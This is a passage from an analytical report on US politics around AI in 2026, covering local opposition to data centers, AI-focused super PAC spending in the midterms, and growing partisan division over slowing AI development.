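Opposition to wind farms has followed a similar pattern, and its effect on national policy has varied. Hundreds of American counties and towns have restricted wind or solar power, but wind capacity still more than tripled between 2010 and 2023. In Ohio, the opposition changed state law. The state didn't ban large wind and solar plants itself, but since 2021 it has let counties ban them. Ballotpedia's *Local energy policy ballot measures* lists a May 2026 referendum on such a ban in Richland County.

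Local opposition to power lines led Congress to weaken states' ability to block them. In 2005 Congress let federal regulators approve certain lines that states had held up, and in 2021 it extended that power to lines that states had rejected. If enough towns refuse data centers, Congress could respond the same way.

England is the best example of local opposition becoming national policy. In early 2012, about 100 Conservative members of Parliament, many from rural areas, asked the prime minister to cut subsidies for wind farms on land. The party's 2015 manifesto promised to end new subsidies and give local people the final say. After it won, the government tightened the planning rules so much that local councils approved hardly any new turbines until a Labour government relaxed the rules in 2024. The change took about three years, which would be quick enough to matter on all but the shortest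 AI timelines. But wind power kept growing despite the restriction, because developers kept building wind farms at sea.

Data centers may be more likely to become a national target in the United States than wind farms were. Most Americans tell pollsters they support more wind power, even if they object to turbines nearby. If the rest of the country resembles New Jersey, data centers lack majority support.

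Maine is already close to restricting data centers statewide. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium earlier in 2026, but her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban, and she will work with larger Democratic majorities in the legislature. MultiState notes that communities across the country turned to ballot measures after Mills's veto.

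## What candidates and campaign money achieved in 2026

Texas also elected a governor who had called for a moratorium on data centers. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, on the same day as the local ballot measures. In Ohio and South Carolina, Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans after campaigns in which data centers were an issue. Groups that want AI regulated spent heavily, and two of them saw every candidate they attacked lose. Results like these could frighten politicians into slowing AI. But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that night, and it is hard to find a race that AI decided.

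### The main spenders

Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and preemption, a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the group's biggest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna.

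Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its three super PACs had reported about half that by July. The network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot fully reconcile the two figures.

By the fall, some of Leading the Future's backers had doubts. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

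Public First, its main rival, wants binding safety rules for frontier developers and supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. The company barred the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to a Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Other donors may have supplied that money, though Anthropic's gift presumably made it easier to spare.

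Two smaller groups attacked candidates directly over AI. Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June with support from tech workers, union members and AI safety researchers. It attacked industry-backed candidates in both parties. Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked Republicans and announced $4 million in spending. Gage calls both groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Their wins would therefore not necessarily help slow AI.

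Published spending totals differ because they cover different groups and periods. The largest, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry, which used similar methods and spent about twice as much as the AI groups.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First networks, primaries only | Sledge |
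| $72.3 million | Super PACs focused on AI, as of November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of White's total, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with Stan's figure. Of the $72.3 million, groups that favor regulation spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million from the industry's side. All of these sums exclude spending by nonprofits that influence elections without reporting to federal regulators.

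Even the larger AI total is small by the year's standards. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two big networks spent much of their primary money for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Sledge puts the networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million. Stan reports more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, or about $23 million in total. Rogelberg (2026) reports $27 million, which may include spending by allied groups.

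Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supported a data center moratorium. Lasher's position gave other legislators less reason to conclude from Bores's loss that writing an AI safety law would end their careers. Lasher rebuked both AI companies in his victory speech for trying to pick the winner, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry.

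Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Dean Ball, who was about to lead "strategic futures" at OpenAI, even suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores.

A voter who wanted AI slowed had reason to choose either man, so the result does not measure how many such voters there were. It is also weak evidence of what the money did. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him and still lost. He might have done worse without that support, or the amount spent might have put off voters who disliked both companies.

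A result in Utah on the same day was more encouraging for supporters of AI regulation. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

After New York, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Although Leading the Future was founded to discourage regulation, it spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

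### Four statewide races

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown led Senator Jon Husted by 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent of the vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). The cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credits his focus on affordability, which could include worries about data centers and electricity bills. David Niven, a political scientist in Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor was President Trump's falling popularity.

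Hinojosa won 56 percent of the vote in Texas, where Abbott had won by more than 10 points four years earlier. Abbott began the year with $105 million and Hinojosa with $3 million or $4 million. In Radcliffe (2026), *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, the political scientist Calvin Jillson says Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong except be a visible Republican.

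The South Carolina Senate race involved AI money most directly. Annie Andrews, a pediatrician, ran against Darline Graham, who had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on how the spending is counted. This was the network's largest investment in a competitive general election race. Andrews led by about 51 percent to 47 with 86 percent of the vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026).

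These three races were more about data centers than AI itself. The Senate race in Michigan came closer to testing voters' support for slowing AI. Three weeks before the election, the Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and said AI was the most important issue in the campaign. Guardrails Alliance supported him, while a pro-AI group spent about $1 million on his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers.

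Rogers lost to an opponent who had called for a ban on superintelligence. A candidate can therefore take that position and still win a competitive state, at least in a good year for his party. The result does not show that the position helped the winner, because he announced it late and tied AI closely to jobs and the cost of living.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races. Ohio is the most plausible case because Brown's lead was so small. Under the assumptions in the earlier vote-shift formula, about 5 percent of Ohio's voters would have had to base their vote on data centers to produce that lead, compared with about 11 percent in South Carolina. Surveys suggest that 1 to 3 percent of voters nationally decided mainly on AI or data centers, so the issue probably contributed to these victories without being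 enough to cause them.

### Eleven defeats out of eleven

Tomorrow Together attacked six candidates in the general election and Guardrails Alliance attacked five. All of them lost, and Gage reports the record as 11 for 11. Both groups targeted Husted, so the record covers only ten people.

Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. If the groups' money had no effect, and each of those Republicans already had an 85 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 23 percent of the time if the races were independent (0.85⁹). In a wave election, all nine losing is even more likely because the same national mood hurts all of them at once.

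The groups also chose their targets late, when it was already clear which Republicans were at risk of losing. Guardrails Alliance launched its campaign on October 7 (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), and Tomorrow Together announced its spending about a week later.

The tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave cannot explain his loss. His defeat deserves a closer look than the other nine, though many things besides AI could have decided a single race.

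Public First's record makes it somewhat easier to separate the effect of party from that of AI policy, because the network backed candidates from both parties who favored AI safety rules. All four general election Democrats that Gage lists won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Some of these Democrats would have won anyway, and the losing Republicans might have lost by more without the support, but party predicted the results better than AI policy did.

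High win rates can be just as misleading. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, said after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also had a high win rate in the primaries, where 25 of the 28 candidates it supported won, but it lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election.

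Many of the advertisements also had nothing to do with AI, so they cannot show how voters respond to it. Curi reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject.

Democratic candidates were less hesitant, airing ads that attacked technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). To test whether the ads worked, researchers could compare those Democrats with others in similar districts, but they would have to account for campaigns airing such ads where they expect them to work.

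### Comparing South Carolina with other races

If data centers won votes for Andrews, South Carolina should have moved toward the Democrats more than similar states did. Trump won the state by 17.9 points in 2024 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). Andrews led by about 4, so the swing, or change in the margin between the parties, was about 22 points.

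| Race | Trump's lead in 2024 | Democrat's lead in 2026 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate (Andrews) | 17.9 | about 4 | about 22 |
| Ohio Senate (Brown) | 11.2 | 1.9 | about 13 |
| Texas governor (Hinojosa) | 13.7 | at least 12 | at least 26 |
| Texas Senate (Talarico) | 13.7 | 20 | about 34 |

The 2026 figures are election-night counts, and the Texas Senate figure is based on only 69 percent of the vote, so the certified margins could differ by several points. That would not change the overall picture much.

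South Carolina swung about 9 points more than Ohio, where data centers were also an issue, and about 12 points less than the Senate race in Texas. In Texas, Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, did worse than James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate on the same day. This does not mean that the moratorium hurt her, because Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had been in legal trouble for years, while hers, Abbott, was an established and very well-funded governor.

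The estimate also depends on the baseline. Lindsey Graham won the same Senate seat by 10.3 points in 2020. Measured from that race, the swing to Andrews was about 14 points instead of 22. That 8-point difference would hide any effect from data centers, which was probably a point or two at most.

Precinct results would allow a much better test. Researchers could check whether Andrews outperformed other Democrats on the same South Carolina ballot by more in precincts near a proposed data center than elsewhere. The national mood and her party would affect both groups of precincts, so a larger margin over those Democrats near the sites would be fairly good evidence that the issue won her votes.

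### What experiments say about persuasion

Experiments on earlier campaigns give another reason to doubt that the ads decided these races. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments in which real campaigns tried to persuade voters by mail, by phone, in person or with advertising. Compared with similar voters who were not contacted, contacted voters were on average no more likely to choose the campaign's candidate. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own on door-to-door conversations and again found an average effect of zero.

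The rival campaign's ads reached both groups of voters, so they cannot explain this. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the arguments they care about and can rely on each candidate's party to decide how to vote. Campaign contact several months earlier often changed minds, but the effect faded before election day.

They had less evidence on television and online advertising. Later research by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads do win some votes, with larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones. Ads about AI could therefore have mattered in a few very close House races.

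The experiments also tested only contact with voters, and Kalla and Broockman stress that the results don't apply to the positions candidates take. Hinojosa's call for a moratorium could have won votes through news coverage even if no ad about it did. For supporters of slowing AI, persuading a candidate to adopt their position may matter more than paying to advertise it.

Contacting voters did work in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who might switch because of it. Support for data centers may be that unpopular, but finding those voters takes time. Working America, a canvassing organization, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn who was open to persuasion. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman. If ordinary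 targeting won no votes, gaining 10,000 votes would have taken nearly 180,000 conversations.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together started their general election campaigns about four weeks before the vote, too late for this approach. To use it in 2028, they would have to begin testing messages by that spring.

Campaign contact was also effective in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This gave the two large networks good reason to spend heavily in the primaries, even though the Bores race went badly for one and embarrassed the other. Groups that want AI slowed would probably get more for their money in the 2028 primaries than in the general election.

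### How politicians read the result

Politicians can act on an issue without proof that it cost someone a seat. When Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, which explains the loss at least as well. But the claim helped make the crypto industry look dangerous to oppose, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. The president wanted the law too, so fear of Fairshake was at most part of the reason it passed.

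Brown's return weakens that reputation. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that the industry has now lost a good part of that influence. AI companies copied the strategy but never had a victory as famous as Brown's defeat. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some politicians had moved toward regulation before the November election. By August, Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, had announced a federal bill to regulate data centers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Lasher endorsed aggressive federal regulation after he had won his primary, so fear of losing it cannot have been the reason. The rogue-agent incident that summer may have influenced him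 more.

Hinojosa's victory could change policy soonest. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that she wants a moratorium to last until the Texas legislature meets in January and passes what she calls "real protections". Her moratorium would be brief unless lawmakers extended it, and protections for electricity customers or water supplies might not delay AI at all. El-Sayed's proposed ban on superintelligence would restrict the most capable systems directly, but he would need Congress to pass it.

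Politicians may therefore conclude from 2026 that opposing data centers is safe and taking the AI industry's money is risky, but they could act on both lessons without slowing AI. A stronger sign of electoral pressure to slow AI would be if incumbents who accepted industry money in 2026 voted for a binding limit on frontier systems before their next election.

The groups are all preparing for 2028. Leading the Future says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort", and Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said after the election that "we showed our might". His network still hopes to win over both parties, but that may get harder. In their newsletter, Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return with a much more partisan plan. If the industry gives up on Democrats, candidates and voters may begin to see slowing AI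 as a Democratic cause.

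## Whether the parties are dividing over AI

In 2023, Republican voters worried more about AI than Democratic voters did. By the summer of 2026 Democrats worried more, and that September their leaders competed to warn about AI while President Trump dismissed the warnings. Partisan sorting, in which supporters of each party come to hold opposite views on an issue, has therefore begun on AI. The parties differ little, though, in wanting a slower pace. In YouGov's spring polling, Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast.

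### How voters traded places

Pew has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the two parties were equally concerned (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A year later, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, according to the Associated Press.

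Most of the change between 2023 and 2025 came from Republicans, whose concern fell by 9 points while Democrats' concern rose by 5. Trump returned to office in between and promoted AI, which may be why Republicans became less concerned.

Trust in the government to regulate AI followed control of the presidency even more closely. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were the more skeptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In a separate Pew survey two months into Trump's term, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 percent trusted the United States.

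These answers are poor evidence of whether people want AI regulated, since someone can want strict rules and doubt that this president would write good ones. In Public Citizen's polling memo, which is more direct evidence, 71 percent of Republicans preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI.

The parties look further apart when pollsters ask how much harm AI could do. In May, YouGov (2026) found Democrats 13 points more likely than Republicans to be pessimistic about AI's long-term impact. In September, Democrats were 24 points more likely to call its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

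| Answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term impact (YouGov) | May 2026 | 46% | 59% |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | Spring 2026 | 66% | 71% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 29% | 53% |
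| Oppose a data center in their community (exit poll) | November 2026 | 62% | 87% |

Only the two Pew rows are based on the same question, so the 2026 rows do not form a trend. YouGov asked about serious risks after Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and there is no earlier answer to the same question to show how much of the 24-point gap was new.

Supporters of the two parties may disagree much more about pausing AI development than about whether it is moving too fast. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55 percent of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause. In the survey that Krueger cites, 70 percent of Democrats supported a pause until Congress acts. This 43-point difference probably overstates the gap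 between the parties, because MAGA supporters are the Republicans closest to Trump and the two polls may have asked different questions. But a Republican who says AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause, the policy that would slow it most.

### Data centers across party lines

Opposition to data centers grew in both parties in 2026. In January, 28 percent of Americans opposed building one within three miles of their home, and by October half did, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). In July, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) described a rise among voters of every affiliation. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that views had also become more polarized over the same six months. Both findings can be true if opposition grew everywhere but fastest among Democrats.

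In the CBS exit poll, majorities of Democrats (87 percent), independents (78 percent) and Republicans (62 percent) opposed a data center in their community, despite the large gap between the parties. Opposition was weaker among MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll, where 40 percent of them opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one.

CBS News found that Republicans who opposed data centers still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates had publicly opposed data centers themselves, so their supporters may have seen no reason to punish the party over the issue.

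### Trump and the Republican critics

The September argument began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei's essay followed four days later. Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said that he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", according to the Associated Press. Hallas (2026) pointed out in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that this put him at odds with industry leaders and many in Congress.

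Trump's allies gave Republican voters reasons to agree with him. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the president on AI, called the panic over AI a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Lowe Doescher wrote in the conservative Washington Examiner that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies (2026, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*). A reader who trusts these claims could conclude that slowing AI is a cause for Democrats and large companies.

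Other Republicans broke with the president. Two days after Amodei's essay, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a pause a few days earlier. Michigan voters who wanted AI slowed could have picked either man, so El-Sayed's victory is even weaker evidence that his position won votes.

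Rogers had also backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause" on them. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the most vocal Republican supporters of state AI laws, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Most of these Republicans answer to voters in one state, where a data center or a rising power bill can matter more than the president's view.

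Trump signed the accord with AI companies at the end of September, before the election. Two days after the election, his former press secretary, Sean Spicer, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party should go further. Spicer (2026) wrote that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety but could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's accord into law. His plan would make rules on audits and internal controls binding but would not necessarily delay any AI system. It would let Republicans support AI legislation and still present themselves as loyal to Trump.

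Groups that want AI rules are trying to win more support from Republicans and conservatives. In July, Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to do this (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### The Democrats' turn in September

Democrats had been cautious a few weeks before Coxon resigned. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, and about half did not respond, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to offering an argument: "A pause is fine — but then what?" Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the silence was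 a big strategic error. He imagined Vice President JD Vance backing a data center moratorium before most Democrats did.

Within a day of Coxon's post, at least 22 elected officials had replied to it with calls for AI legislation, and all but three were Democrats. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, takes this count from a post on X. It covers only politicians who chose to reply there, so it probably exaggerates how partisan the reaction was. But several likely candidates did move quickly:

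- Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI safety bills the next day. On September 18 he ordered the state to speed up a law on independent oversight and "kill switches" for shutting systems down.
- Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.
- Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, said on national television that AI "of course" threatens humanity.
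- Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the companies' laboratories, legislation from Congress and an international AI treaty.

Some House Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Most of these proposals are for oversight. Khanna's certification rule could delay a release, and a treaty could impose any limits its members agreed on. But these candidates were competing over who took the danger most seriously, not who would slow AI the most. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said he wanted a system "that allows the research to continue".

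Their everyday messages were narrower still. Mills and Curi describe an analysis of nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible Democratic contenders between January 1 and October 15. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in the releases, where technology became the second most common topic, behind jobs and the economy. But these mentions focused on data centers and bans on phones in schools, neither of which has much to do with superintelligence. Reset Tech, which commissioned the analysis, is a nonprofit that wants technology regulated, so it had a reason to emphasize the increase.

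Cait Conley, a Democrat in a close House race in New York, won cheers at a September rally by promising to ban data centers. The Associated Press noted that nobody there directly mentioned AI itself or its risks.

### Doubts on the left

Some on the left criticized the new alarm. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that "mass panic" is the worst setting for sound policy and that the government could use existing laws. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very fast, and Wimbish and Dayen suspected that this, more than safety, explained the companies' interest in slowing down. They called the companies' plan to coordinate with each other "cartelization".

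Their suspicion resembles Sacks's, though they come from the other side of politics. A binding slowdown could still delay dangerous systems even if the companies have a financial motive. But the critics have a good case against exempting companies from antitrust law so that they can agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Democrats who agree with the critics may prefer breaking up or taxing AI companies to slowing AI. Even if voters came to associate the issue with Democrats, the party might not agree on what to do about it.

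### Leaders first, voters later

The standard account of how an issue comes to divide the parties is *Issue Evolution*, a 1989 book by Edward Carmines and James Stimson that uses civil rights as its example. In the 1950s, members of Congress from both parties held a mix of views on civil rights. The parties separated sharply in 1964, when Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential nominee, voted against the Civil Rights Act that a Democratic president had championed. Voters noticed, and over the following years their views and loyalties lined up with the new division.

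Eric Schickler later disputed the order of events in *Racial Realignment* (2016), which showed that Democratic voters and state parties outside the South were already moving toward civil rights in the 1930s and 1940s, long before national leaders acted. Opposition to data centers fits his account better than the earlier one, since local opponents organized while most presidential hopefuls were still avoiding the subject.

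For AI's wider risks, the evidence that people follow leaders is more worrying to supporters of a bipartisan slowdown. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people during a campaign. In 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore opposed it. As the campaign went on, people's views on the plan increasingly matched their choice of candidate. Lenz found that few had switched candidates over the plan, and that most had learned their candidate's position and then adopted it.

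In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how far voters follow a party leader on policy. Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully tell some randomly chosen people that he held one view and tell others that he held the opposite. Republicans became more likely to take whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him.

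Trump has now given researchers the same opportunity on AI. They could tell one group of Republicans that he called warnings about AI a hoax and another that he signed a safety accord, then ask both whether AI should be slowed. A large difference between their answers would mean that Republican opinion depends heavily on what he says, so he could as easily raise their support for a slowdown as lower it.

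But his influence has limits. In August 2021, some of the crowd at his rally in Alabama booed when he recommended COVID-19 vaccines. After he had promoted AI for nearly two years, 62 percent of Republican voters opposed a data center in their area. People seem to rely less on a leader when they expect to be harmed themselves. Few people can judge from experience whether an AI system might escape control, so voters may rely more on party leaders on that question.

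### Climate change and COVID-19

American opinion on climate change divided slowly along party lines. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The gap had grown by roughly 35 points in ten years, or about 3.5 points a year.

The parties divided over COVID-19 within weeks. In February 2020 Trump accused Democrats of politicizing the virus and called it "their new hoax". By mid-March, about eight weeks after the first confirmed American case, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans told Pew that the virus was a major threat to the country's health. By July the gap had grown from 26 points to 39.

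The parties have so far divided over AI faster than they did over climate change, but much more slowly than over COVID-19. On Pew's question about concern over AI, the balance between the parties shifted by 14 points in the two years to 2025, or 7 a year. If it kept shifting at that rate, by the November 2028 election the share of Democrats who are concerned would be about 25 points higher than the share of Republicans, which is roughly the current gap between the parties on local data centers.

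The parties may have begun dividing faster over AI in September 2026, because the president dismissed a warning of mass harm while the other party took it up, as happened with COVID-19 in early 2020. YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties that month, close to the 26 points Pew found in March 2020. But COVID-19 also brought school closings and mask rules, which made people choose a side in daily life, whereas nobody has yet had to give up anything for an AI slowdown.

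The pandemic also suggests that Congress can still act together soon after the public divides. On March 25, 2020, the Senate passed a $2 trillion relief package by 96 to 0. A law restricting a profitable industry would meet more resistance, though, than one that gave people money.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that, in decades of news coverage of climate change, messages from Democratic politicians appeared earlier and more often than skeptical messages from Republicans. Republican voters seem to have become doubtful partly in reaction to Democrats. If the same happens with AI, competition among the 2028 Democratic contenders could reduce Republican support for a slowdown even if Trump never mentions the subject again.

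### The case for making it one party's cause

Voters have begun to connect the issue with Democrats. Smith reported for NBC News in *Poll* (2026) that voters in March thought neither party was handling AI well. By September, likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI. POLITICO found in October that supporting data centers had gone from a slight advantage for candidates to a disadvantage, and that Democrats were benefiting as they moved to oppose them. Articles such as The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) will probably strengthen the connection, whether or not the backlash actually moved votes.

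The Democrats' 21-point advantage in the Hart Research exit poll, reported by NJTODAY.NEWS, is the largest figure and deserves the most caution. Climate Power, which commissioned the poll, has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign against data centers. Independent polls support the direction of the result but not its size. The figure also concerns data centers and electricity more than the pace of AI.

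Parties tend to act on the issues they "own", meaning those on which the public trusts them more than the other party. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan found that a governing party passes more legislation and spends more money on those issues. Bipartisan agreement can leave an issue with no party that feels obliged to act. If both parties say AI is moving too fast and neither passes a law, voters who care about the issue can reward or blame neither party.

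If the parties fought over AI, voters would also have a clear choice, which *The American Voter* listed among the conditions for voting on an issue. Activists could press candidates for specific promises in the 2028 Democratic primaries, and a president who had made them would take office with a party that expected action.

The best precedent is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, which Democrats passed without any Republican votes. Republicans cut much of its support for clean energy in July 2025, about three years later. On short timelines, a law that lasted only three years might still be enough, because if it took effect early in 2029, it would cover the rest of the period those timelines describe.

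A temporary law would be weaker than it sounds, since AI companies that expected a repeal could keep buying chips and preparing to resume. Egan also found that parties respond less to public opinion on the issues they own. A Democratic law might therefore follow the priorities of the party's activists, who could care more about breaking up AI companies than about delaying their systems.

### The case for keeping both parties

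Trump can veto any bill until January 20, 2029. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. On the shortest AI timelines, a slowdown that only Democrats support would come too late. Supporters would need to persuade either Trump or enough Republicans to override his veto.

Sorting would also leave fewer votes to win, as an example based on the exit poll illustrates. Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the Democratic candidate opposes data centers and the Republican supports them. Count everyone who does not oppose a local data center as a supporter, and assume that 3 percent of voters in every group decide on this issue. For every 100 voters in each party, 62 Republicans agree with the Democratic candidate and 13 Democrats agree with the Republican one.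 The margin would then move toward the Democrat by:

2 × 3% × (62 − 13) / 200 ≈ 1.5 points

If opposition rose to 95 percent among Democrats and fell to 20 percent among Republicans, only 20 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats would disagree with their own party's candidate, and the shift would be less than half a point. To bring the shift back to 1.5 points, the share of voters deciding on the issue would have to rise from 3 to about 10 percent. A party fight could raise that share enough, but much of the new attention would come from people who were already certain to vote for their party.

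The risk that a later government will reverse a slowdown matters more on longer timelines. If the most capable systems would otherwise arrive in the mid-2030s, a slowdown would have to survive at least one change of government. A law that both parties had voted for would probably last longer, because either party would have to admit a mistake to repeal it.

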